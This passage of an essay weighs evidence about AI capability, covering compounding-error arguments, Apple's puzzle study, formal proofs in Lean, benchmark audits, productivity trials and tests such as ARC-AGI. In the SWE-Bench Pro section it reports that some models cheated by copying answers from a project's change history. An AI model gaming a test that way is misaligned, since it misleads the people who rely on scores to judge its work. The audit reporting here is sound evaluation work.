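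Whether errors are independent makes a large difference. Suppose a model makes no errors on 90% of tasks but goes wrong at one step in ten on the rest. Its average error rate is still 1% per step, but it completes about 90% of 100-step tasks, rather than the 37% expected if errors were independent, because its errors are concentrated in a few tasks.

The error rate probably also varies within a text. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that only about 5–10% of tokens depend heavily on distant context. The rest mostly follow from grammar and the words just before them. If 90 tokens in a 1,000-token answer each carry a 1% risk of error and the others almost none, the answer is correct about 40% of the time, far more often than if every token carried that risk. Accuracy still declines exponentially, however, if the number of risky tokens grows in proportion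 to length. The paper suggests that this number grows more slowly, and perhaps stops growing, but it does not measure this directly and describes its account as a synthesis rather than a derivation.

The assumption that errors are permanent is the one that engineers can most easily remove. Suppose a program checks the work as it goes along. For mathematics this could be a proof checker, which accepts or rejects each step, and for software it could be a set of tests. If the work goes wrong with probability *e* at each step, and the system repairs a fault with probability *r* at each later step, the chance that the work is in good order settles at

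$$\frac{r}{r+e}$$

With *e* at 1% and *r* at 20%, the chance that the work is sound is about 95%, whether the task takes 100 steps or 100,000. Error correction makes the steps depend on one another, since the state of the work at step 100 depends on which earlier errors the system has fixed. LeCun's formula multiplies the chances of avoiding a mistake at each step, which is wrong for a system that can go back and fix its mistakes.

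But dependence between steps can also make errors more likely. A model that has made a mistake may treat it as a fact and build on it. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a rough formula in which every earlier error raises the later error rate. If the rate starts at 1% and each expected error adds one percentage point, the rate reaches about 2.7% by the hundredth step. These values are illustrative, as nobody has fitted the formula to a real model.

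Supporters of LeCun make a similar argument that does not assume independence. According to a summary quoted in *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, a model predicts well only while the text before it resembles its training text, and every token it adds moves the text slightly further away. This is plausible for a model trained only on human writing, but less so for current models, which are also trained on their own attempts at long tasks. Researchers have to measure how far a model drifts, because no formula can settle it beforehand.

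The definition of success also matters. An essay with a clumsy sentence can still be good. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) therefore defines success as coming within a chosen distance of a reference answer. For code, that distance could be the number of failed tests. LeCun's formula fits best where one wrong step ruins the whole answer and nothing checks the work. Long legal citations and lists of facts can meet both conditions, so the formula is still a useful warning to anyone who relies on unchecked output.

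### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025 six researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested models that write out long reasoning before they answer. They chose four puzzles whose difficulty they could increase gradually and used simulators to check every move. In one, Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The other three involved swapping coloured checkers, rearranging blocks and ferrying people across a river.

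The researchers compared reasoning models with similar models that answered more directly. On easy puzzles the direct models did as well or better, on moderately hard ones the reasoning models did better, and beyond a certain difficulty both kinds failed completely. As the puzzles approached that difficulty, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although they had not reached their output limit. Giving them the algorithm for Tower of Hanoi hardly helped.

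Many critics of language models took the collapse as evidence that the models do not really reason. Alex Lawsen disputed this in a reply that listed the AI model Claude Opus as co-author. Lawsen later called the reply a joke and admitted it contained mistakes, but it raised some real problems with the experiment. Some of the larger river puzzles had no solution, so the models could not have passed them. The longest Tower of Hanoi solutions exceeded the models' output limit. The models did well when asked for a short program that solves Tower of Hanoi, instead of a list of moves.

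These objections explain only part of the result. Models were already failing river puzzles that did have solutions, sometimes within the first few moves. If a move takes about ten tokens to write, a limit of 64,000 tokens has room for the 4,095 moves that 12 discs require, but the models collapsed well before that. Asking for a program can show that a model knows the method, but not that it can carry out the method move by move, which was the task Apple had set.

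Compounding errors explain much of the sudden drop in Tower of Hanoi, because each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves. The table is based on an assumed constant 1% chance of a mistake per move, with no corrections.

| Discs | Moves needed | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% |

A model that is equally accurate at every move would therefore seem to lose the ability to reason somewhere between six and eight discs. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) offers a related explanation, in which small random errors accumulate inside the network. The network can tolerate them up to a threshold, beyond which its accuracy falls quickly. The theory fitted several tasks but failed on at least one, plain addition by one of the models tested. Neither explanation accounts for the early failures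 in the river puzzles, so the experiment did find weaknesses. But "collapse of reasoning" poorly describes the Tower of Hanoi results.

### A million moves without an error

Five months later, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reported a system that solved Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, making all 1,048,575 moves correctly. The system used relatively small language models without special training in reasoning.

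It did so by giving each move to a separate model call. Each call received only the information needed for that move, so the model did not have to keep track of a long history. The system asked for the same move several times and accepted an answer once it had *k* more votes than any other. It also threw away responses with warning signs, such as the wrong format, because a model that gets the format wrong may also get the move wrong.

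If a single response is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong responses agree with one another (the worst case), the vote picks the right move with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

The next table shows what this does to a 1% error rate, assuming that the responses are independent.

| Votes ahead (*k*) | Chance of a wrong move | Chance of 100 correct moves | Chance of 1,048,575 correct moves |
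|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 1 in 100 | 37% | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | 99% | practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 99.99% | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | more than 99.99% | 99% |

Requiring a lead of four votes takes only about four times as many responses as not voting, because the responses nearly always agree. But voting helps only if the right answer is the most common one. If a model gets a certain kind of move right 40% of the time and makes the same mistake the rest of the time, requiring a lead of four lowers its success rate on that move to about 17%.

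The experiment refutes the claim that no system built from language models can carry out a million dependent steps without error. It does not refute Apple's finding, which was about one model writing out a whole solution, an approach that Meyerson and colleagues agree is hopeless at such lengths. Unlike Apple's models, their system also relied on people to divide the task into single moves beforehand, and on ordinary software to count the votes and pass the discs' positions from one call to the next.

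Tower of Hanoi suits this approach unusually well because a simple rule gives every move and it is always clear whether two answers match. Someone planning a marketing campaign cannot list the million steps in advance, and two good answers to the same step may be very different. Meyerson and colleagues leave finding the right steps to others. But for tasks that people already know how to break into small, checkable pieces, a 1% error rate is no longer a reason to think the whole task is impossible.

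### Limits that do bind

Some impossibility theorems hold without qualification. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will stop or run for ever. If such a program, H, existed, someone could write another program, D, that reads the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program would stop if given its own text. D runs for ever if H outputs yes and stops if H outputs no. When D is given its own text, H's output about D is wrong either way, so H cannot exist.

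By Rice's theorem, nearly every question about what programs do is undecidable, meaning that no program can answer it correctly in every case. One example is whether a program will ever delete a file. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) survey dozens of limits relevant to AI and conclude that results of this kind rule out 100% guarantees of security. They also find that some of the theorems are too specific to be of much use, or have hidden assumptions that limit where they apply.

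Turing's theorem covers all programs, so it applies to any future AI, however intelligent. But it rules out only a method that is right about every possible program. A program that just counts to ten, for example, will clearly stop. Engineers can also restrict themselves to programs they know how to check, or guarantee that a program stops by having a computer shut it down after an hour. So the conclusion about security is true of a universal checker, but a developer may still be able to prove that one carefully designed program never deletes a file.

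Theorems about learning have a similar gap. Brcic and Yampolskiy describe the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that all learning methods do equally well on average if every possible problem is equally likely. In most of those problems, the past has no connection with the future. Real photographs, languages and illnesses have patterns, and a method that suits those patterns can do far better than average.

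Undecidability therefore seldom helps to predict whether AI will be able to translate a contract, diagnose a disease or write a program. People do all of these without solving any undecidable problem in general, and a machine would not have to either. Undecidability matters when someone claims perfection. If a company says its scanner can tell, for every possible program, whether it will ever leak data, we know the claim is false without testing the scanner. No theorem rules out the weaker claim that the scanner catches 99% of the leaks in ordinary business software, so that claim has to be tested.

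## How are demonstrations of today's AI checked?

People outside an AI company can check some of its demonstrations but have to take others largely on trust. Viewers of Google's best-known AI video of 2023 could not try what it showed, whereas anyone with enough computing power can recheck Anthropic's 2026 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. But even a correct proof doesn't show how much people helped with it or whether AI makes ordinary work faster.

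### Google's Gemini video

In December 2023 Google published a video in which its new model, Gemini, seemed to watch a person's hands and chat about what they were doing. According to the BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better*, Google's staff had given Gemini still pictures and typed prompts, rather than video and voice.

| What viewers saw | What Google's staff did |
|---|---|
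| Gemini identified a rubber duck after someone squeezed it | Showed a still picture and typed that the duck squeaked |
| Gemini followed a ball under moving cups | Typed where the ball started and showed stills of each swap |
| Gemini invented a geography game | Typed the rules, with examples of a right and a wrong answer |

Google had disclosed most of this itself. *How it's Made* (Chen, 2023), a blog post published alongside the video, gave many of the prompts. The staff showed Gemini two worked examples before testing it on the cups, and Chen admits that swapping two empty cups sometimes confused the model. When they showed it pictures of hand gestures and asked what the person was doing, they added "Hint: it's a game." But the note under the video mentioned only that Google had sped up the responses, and most viewers presumably never read the blog post.

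Sissie Hsiao, a Google executive, called the video "completely real" apart from some shortening (Robison, 2023, *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*). That is defensible if she meant that Gemini produced the answers. Together, the video and the blog post are decent evidence that Gemini could answer typed questions about pictures when given hints, but not that it could follow live video, which is what people thought they had seen. Viewers of any robot video have to worry about this kind of hidden help too.

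Google later offered developers a version that accepts live camera and microphone input, as Google's *Gemini 2.0* describes. So a critic who concluded from the editing that no such system was coming would also have been wrong.

### The ten Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed over a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom lists on a website. In October 2025 the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that OpenAI's GPT-5 had identified solutions to ten that were "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then announced that it had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* quotes Bloom's reply that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation". The Decoder explains that "open" on Bloom's site means only that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found papers that already contained the solutions,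 and Weil deleted his post.

Bloom could correct the claim quickly because it was about particular problems and papers that anyone could look up. Although the claim was false, it was easier to check than Google's video.

Some of the criticism understated what GPT-5 had done. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that GPT-5 had "scraped answers off the internet and regurgitated them". But the solutions were scattered through decades of publications, and the person who kept the list had missed them. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), published by OpenAI the following month, accurately describes the achievement as locating published solutions to ten problems. GPT-5 had shown that it could usefully search the literature, but Weil's post presented this as an ability to do original mathematics.

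Mathematicians now often check whether an AI solution is new as well as correct. In January 2026 an AI system solved Erdős problem 728. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), a forum member called KoishiChan, who had often found earlier solutions to problems that AI had supposedly solved, searched for one and found nothing. Problem 397, however, had already appeared in a 2012 test for choosing China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026).

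A search that finds no earlier version of a solution can be strong evidence that the solution is new. Suppose half of all correct AI solutions repeat something already published, and a good searcher would find 90% of the earlier versions. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the solution is new rises from 50% to 91%.

Many AI solutions at that time were wrong. Google DeepMind tried its research agent on 700 of the problems, and *LeanMarathon* (2026) cites its finding that only 13 of 200 candidate solutions (6.5%) were "meaningfully correct". The agent still solved four open problems by itself. In May 2026, seven months after Weil's false alarm, an OpenAI model disproved a prominent conjecture of Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI had outside mathematicians check the proof, and they wrote a companion paper explaining it. Bloom's comments,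 quoted by Marcus in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*, suggest that people had missed the disproof because most of those who worked on the conjecture believed it and were trying to prove it.

### What Lean checks

Lean is a programming language for mathematics. Somebody writes out the definitions, the theorem and every step of the proof, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows by the rules of logic. If the kernel accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the axioms, whether a famous professor or a chatbot wrote the proof.

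The history of Fermat's Last Theorem shows how much work this can save. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. A large prize offered for a proof in 1908 attracted 621 wrong proofs in its first year. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993, but two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap. Wiles took about a year to repair it.

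In August 2026, dozens of agents running Anthropic's model Claude rewrote the proof in Lean. In 11 days they produced 13 million lines and about 29,500 intermediate theorems. Anthropic reports that Lean accepted the whole proof, so an unnoticed gap like the one Wiles had to repair is now unlikely.

Lean is software and can have bugs. In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a few lines long, that Lean marked as correct. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains that two parts of Lean gave different results for reading one character from an extremely distant position in a text. Lean's logical definition gave an empty text, but the compiled program returned the entire original. The bogus proof used both results to show that an empty text was not empty, and one can prove anything from a contradiction.

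The fault was outside the kernel, and the trick is easy to catch because Lean can list every axiom a proof relies on. The bogus proof's list includes an extra axiom that amounts to trusting the compiled program. Claude's proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Anthropic also checked Claude's proof with two independent programs. Lean's developers fixed the bug within five days.

### What a Lean proof leaves open

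Lean checks a proof of the theorem as typed, which may not be the theorem that was meant. Suppose someone translating Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean required n to be both greater than 2 and less than 2. No number meets that condition, so there could be no counterexample, and Lean would accept a very short proof of a worthless statement. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI work in formal mathematics, therefore separates whether a proof is valid from whether the typed theorem matches the intended one and whether the result is new or important.

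For Fermat's theorem the match is easy to confirm, because the statement takes one line and one of the checking programs compared it with the version already in Mathlib, the main public library of Lean mathematics. Confirming the match for hundreds of results at once is harder. In October 2026 OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems, and Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) looked at them four days later in *On mass-produced math*. About 42% came with a complete Lean proof, but nobody had yet confirmed that the typed statements matched the original problems. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for new mathematics.

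Correct proofs also don't show how often the system fails. OpenAI's model had tried about 4,000 problems and solved or partly solved around 9% of them. An earlier announcement had given a rate of 45%. A checker can discard the roughly 3,600 failures, but anyone who wants to predict whether the model will solve the next problem needs to know about them.

The local smoothing conjecture is a stronger test of AI than Fermat's theorem because no human proof existed to follow. The conjecture, from 1991, is roughly that waves can focus very sharply only for a short time. *OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现* (张, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes how OpenAI's model proved it on 18 October 2026 and how the proof was in Lean a day later. OpenAI then put the proof online, where others can run the check.

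OpenAI announced two other results on the same day. One disproved a standard assumption about how long certain logic problems take to solve, and three specialists agreed to lead a group that would study and explain the proof. They warned that their participation did not certify the proof, and that others had to be able to reconstruct and question the argument. The other result concerned the equations of particle physics. Lean had accepted that proof too, but OpenAI did not publish it at first, on the advice of outside experts. Until it does, outsiders cannot repeat the check and must rely on OpenAI's statement that it took place.

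Specialists still have to work out *why* a theorem is true. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the new manuscripts "raw research data". Henry Yuen, a computer scientist who read another of the company's proofs, complained that it passes too quickly over its most interesting step. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he grants that there is a Lean proof and adds, "But that doesn't give me any understanding." His complaint about the paper is fair, but it is no reason to doubt the theorem.

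### How much did people help?

A finished proof doesn't show how many of its important ideas came from a person. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* states that people wrote no mathematics for the proof apart from the one-line goal. They did sometimes set priorities, with instructions such as "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon."

Claude also had help from a published version of Wiles's argument, which it followed, and from earlier Lean projects, from which it adapted 106 files. Its first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the work. They succeeded only after Anthropic moved them to a platform, designed by researchers, that kept a shared map of which theorems still needed proofs. The proof is no less impressive as a feat of checking, but it is not evidence that Claude could have discovered the argument.

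All of these details come from Anthropic, which published excerpts from Claude's reasoning, most of them chosen by Claude. Outsiders can therefore recheck the whole proof, but they can't see every instruction that people gave.

This matters more when no program can check the result. In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had done doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work his team had shared with Claude (*Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 2026).

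Claude may have learned about the Copenhagen work. Anthropic told The New York Times that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026). Mestre did not accuse anyone of deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. It is also possible that two groups looking in similar places found the same thing.

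The dispute makes the discovery more believable. If a separate team had already found essentially the same system, the system is probably real, although in early October nobody yet knew what the enzymes do. It is still unclear whether Claude's agents chose where to look. If experts had to tell them, a company with ten times as many agents would still need those experts.

A dated record of every instruction would settle many questions about how a result was produced. Jiang and colleagues recommend that researchers report the model, the tools, the computing power and each human intervention along with the result. OpenAI included its prompts with only ten of the results it released in October.

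A complete record would not settle every argument about credit. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes a dispute over OpenAI's solution of a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow, which took roughly 10,000 agents and cost millions of dollars. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, questioned whether OpenAI had rushed to pursue a direction it learned about from his work with a colleague. If OpenAI did get the direction from them, the solution would be just as correct, but it would be weaker evidence that AI can work out how to approach a hard problem on its own.

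### SWE-bench Verified

Most work has no equivalent of Lean, so developers often rely on benchmarks. Somebody then has to make sure the tasks are fair and the system hasn't seen the answers.

SWE-bench Verified, for a time the standard benchmark for programming, has 500 real problems from public software projects. A model gets a description of the problem and the code as it was before anyone fixed it. Hidden tests then check whether the model's fix works. Three engineers reviewed each problem before OpenAI published the set in 2024.

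OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of its older models could not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests were too strict. One test required a function name that the description never mentioned, so a correct fix under any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for, and the remaining 5.1% had other faults.

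The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI picked because a model struggled with them, though people sometimes repeat it as if it described the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. Even so, a flawless programmer who failed those 82 would score about 84%. The best models had reached 80.9%, which left little room for honest improvement.

OpenAI also found signs of leaked answers, which make models look better than they are, whereas flawed tests make them look worse. Its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone, enough to add six percentage points to a score. In one case the hidden test required an option called "edit_only" that the description did not clearly ask for, but GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed that it recalled the option from the software's release notes. OpenAI also used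 another model to question three leading models about the problems. Given only a problem's identification number, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the description and the exact fix.

Landgrebe and Smith use this audit in their case against AGI, arguing that it seriously undermines the evidence from benchmarks. It does weaken that evidence, but it doesn't show that the models cannot program, since a model that saw the test problems beforehand may also be able to solve new ones.

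Bayes' rule makes the difference clearer. Suppose a good programmer would solve a problem 90% of the time and a poor one 20% of the time. Success then has a likelihood ratio of 4.5 and raises the listener's belief that a model is a good programmer from 50% to 82%. If the model has seen the answer, the rates might be 95% and 80%, so the ratio is about 1.2 and the belief rises only to 54%. Contamination pushes the ratio towards 1, but to conclude that the model is a *poor* programmer, the listener would need evidence with a ratio below 1, such as failure on fair problems that the model hasn't seen.

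### The replacement had problems too

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, with longer and harder tasks. Leading models scored about 23% on it when it came out, compared with over 70% on the old one. Landgrebe and Smith attribute this gap partly to contamination, though they accept that harder tasks explain some of it. Within eight months, the best score on the public tasks had risen to 80.3%.

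OpenAI then audited this benchmark as well. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws OpenAI's recommendation of the benchmark. If that estimate is right, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Some tests accepted incomplete work. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis also found that some models had cheated by copying the answer from a project's change history.

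The flaws did not favour every system. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, scored 31 on SWE-Bench Pro and between 64 and 84 on other tests. When Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro in its overall ranking with another benchmark, Codex's overall score rose from 65 to 76 and it passed a competitor. A reader who knows only that a benchmark is flawed therefore can't tell whether a score is too high or too low. Test-makers can reduce leaks by keeping questions private, as the makers of the ARC-AGI reasoning tests do with some of theirs, but outsiders then have to trust that the questions are fair.

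### Does AI speed up programmers?

A model can pass every fair test and still not help anyone, perhaps because people spend too long correcting its work. In early 2025, METR ran a trial to test whether AI made experienced programmers more productive (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). Sixteen programmers worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI for each task.

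The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

Because the tasks were assigned at random, the programmers could not have made AI look good or bad by using it only on certain jobs. The trial is also strong evidence that people can misjudge whether a tool is saving them time, so enthusiastic testimonials should be treated with care. It is much weaker evidence about AI in general, because it included only sixteen people, who knew their projects so well that they needed less help than most programmers. The result applies only to the tools of early 2025.

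METR tried to repeat the experiment with tools from late 2025, but the design failed. According to Planned Obsolescence, whose author's colleagues ran the study, programmers dropped out or changed what they worked on because they were afraid of having to do their normal tasks without AI.

Leaving out tasks that programmers don't want to do without AI can hide a real benefit. Suppose half of a programmer's tasks take two hours without AI and one hour with it, while the other half take two hours either way. AI then saves 25% of the time overall. If the programmer keeps the first half out of the study to avoid having to do any of them without AI, the study will find no saving. The programmers' reluctance is some evidence that the newer tools helped them, but the first trial had shown that programmers can be wrong about whether AI saves them time.

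*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed the ordinary work of 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed changes to the code) per developer did double. The share that the company later reversed did not rise, which is evidence that the developers were not just producing bad code faster.

That evidence comes from a real workplace and a far larger group than METR's. But developers under orders to produce twice as many pull requests have a motive to split their work into smaller ones, so twice as many pull requests does not necessarily mean twice as much useful work. And if the share of reversals stays the same while the total doubles, the company has twice as many mistakes to find and undo.

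*AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, 2026) describes how Demirer, Musolff and Yang compared several stages of software development. They found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads.

One likely reason is that writing code is only part of making software. Somebody also has to decide what to build, review the code and test it. If coding takes a third of the time needed for a release and becomes 2.8 times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before, the number of releases rises by only 27%. These proportions are invented, but they show that a large gain in coding speed and a small gain in releases can both be real.

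The download figures are harder to interpret, because the extra releases may be less useful than the old ones, or people may have no more time to try new software than before. Either way, someone who saw only the 180% figure would greatly overestimate how much more software people were getting.

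## What can a critic offer instead of a working system?

A critic can offer a test or a bet and say beforehand which result would count against the criticism. Neither requires building an AI system, but in both the critic accepts part of the burden of proof, because the result could go against them. Several critics have done this since 2010, and some have lost.

### The trophy and the suitcase

In 2010 Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed testing machines for common sense with pairs of sentences. The best-known pair starts with "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." The machine has to identify what is too large. If "large" becomes "small", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase. Levesque called these pairs Winograd schemas, after a similar example in the thesis in which Winograd described SHRDLU.

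People answer such questions without noticing that there is anything to work out. It seemed that a machine would need to know that one thing won't fit inside another if the first is too big or the second too small. The pairs also defeated some obvious tricks, such as always picking the noun nearest the pronoun, which would get one sentence of each pair right and the other wrong, no better than guessing. Levesque ruled out sentences that a program could solve by word association, such as one about a racecar passing a school bus because "it" was going so fast.

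The challenge ran as a competition only once, in 2016, and the best of six systems scored 58% on a qualifying set of pronoun questions. By November 2019 a system had reached 90% on the main collection of schemas, where people score about 95%. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) explain in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* that the successful systems were language models with extra training on pronoun questions. One way to use such a model, without writing any rules about containers, is to replace "it" with "the trophy" and then with "the suitcase", and pick the version the model rates as more probable.

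Marcus helped write that review, as did Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who had developed the challenge with Levesque. They had believed that a system able to solve the schemas would have a reasonable amount of common sense, but they now concluded that this was wrong, partly because the test had faults. Despite the designers' care, word association was enough to solve 37 of the 273 sentences in the standard set. In one of them, a tree falls through a roof and "it" needs repairing. A system can choose the roof because the word "repair" is associated more with roofs than with trees. When other researchers tightened the scoring and changed the questions and training, the models did much worse.

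Kocijan and colleagues may have overcorrected when they wrote that solving the trophy sentence was "not even guaranteed to be progress" towards reliable common sense. The same general method, training large networks to predict text, soon produced models that could hold long conversations and answer questions about whole novels. Solving the schemas was a good early sign of how much the method could achieve, even though it was poor proof of common sense.

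### Chollet's puzzles

François Chollet published the first ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019, while at Google. He was a builder as well as a critic, having written Keras, a popular toolkit for making neural networks. He complained that AI researchers kept measuring skill at tasks a system could practise for. In *ARC Prize 2024*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) say the puzzles are meant to measure how well a system copes with new tasks, which they consider the essence of intelligence.

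A typical puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids. In each pair, the first grid might contain green outlines on a black background. The second is the same, except that every black square enclosed by green has turned yellow. Outlines with a gap stay empty. The solver then gets a new grid and has to produce its partner. The next puzzle uses a different rule, so remembering this one is little help. People need about 30 seconds on average.

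Chollet has released two harder versions since, with the organisation he co-founded, ARC Prize.

| Version | What the solver has to do | Early AI score | Later AI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Find the rule that changes one grid into another | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computing (o3, December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | The same, but with several rules to combine | 3% (o3, May 2025) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) |
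| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | Learn an unfamiliar game without instructions | Under 1% (March 2026) | 70.3% on the standard setup, 100% on an adapted one (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) |

For years the first version supported Chollet's view. As late as 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 5%. A contest that year, with a target of 85%, raised the best score by specialised systems from 33% to 55.5%. Then OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computing. Chollet accepted the result, although he could have objected that o3 had trained on the public practice puzzles. In a passage quoted by Willison (2024), he wrote that o3 showed an ability to adapt to new tasks "never seen before in the GPT-family models", and that everyone's intuitions about AI would need updating.

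People took about five minutes per puzzle on the second version. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reported that the released version of OpenAI's o3 scored 53% on the old puzzles and 3% on the new ones, and treated scores below 5% as probably noise. So o3's new ability was real but largely failed to carry over to the new puzzles.

For the third version, ARC Prize replaced the grids with small games. One resembles a maze with guards and moving patrols. The player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) said beforehand that this would require new abilities, including exploration, planning and memory. People could solve every game, while leading models scored under 1% at the launch in March 2026. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) had concluded from an earlier preview that AI systems "lack the autonomous learning capabilities central to human intelligence".

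That conclusion held for about six months, until September, when GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize's scores for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

On the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the original Astra, with its reasoning effort set to "none", scored 35.2% on the standard setup and 96.7% on the adapted one. Most of the difference seems to come from what the model can remember. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* advertises the 99.9%, which is a fair measure of the product as OpenAI intends people to use it. But ARC Prize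 thinks a future AGI should manage on the standard setup, and nobody has yet reported a model that does.

ARC Prize had said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI, and it repeated this in September. It pointed out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. It also admitted that it had been wrong to expect machines to need many more moves than people to learn a game. Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of the levels.

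ARC Prize says the series measures the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI, so when models solve one version, it looks for other tasks that people find easy and machines find hard. That is a reasonable way to run a series of tests, but the first version went unsolved for five years and the third, on the adapted setup, for about six months. If critics find it harder and harder to write a test that lasts, that is evidence that the gap is closing.

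### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

On 30 December 2024 Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out the terms. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027.

| Who can do it now | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and explain its plot and characters; do the same for a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without making things up; learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours |
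| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
| The very best people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; turn mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

A panel of judges will decide. They can allow some tailoring for each task, up to about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, but not ten completely separate systems. They are supposed to judge what is technically feasible, so Marcus does not win a task just because nobody has tried it. The mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the mathematical task with Davis, who had framed it. A clarification based on their discussion suggests testing the system on 20 papers from different fields and requiring it to get all 20 right. Marcus and Brundage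 agreed that success on eight tasks would be strong evidence that AI had become general.

Since AI can miss only two tasks, it has to manage at least one of the three that mention a famous prize. This makes the bet much harder for Brundage than the easier tasks suggest. It also gives the judges a lot of discretion, because they will have to decide what "Pulitzer-calibre" means.

Early forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance. In September 2026, in remarks copied to the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus wrote that as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of the bet's ten tasks. That assessment looks too strict. The agents that formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean were doing the mathematical task on an exceptionally hard example, and Astra learned unfamiliar games quickly, although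 they were much simpler than most commercial ones. Neither result meets the bet's full terms, but a judge could reasonably think both tasks were close to being met. The bet remains open for just over a year.

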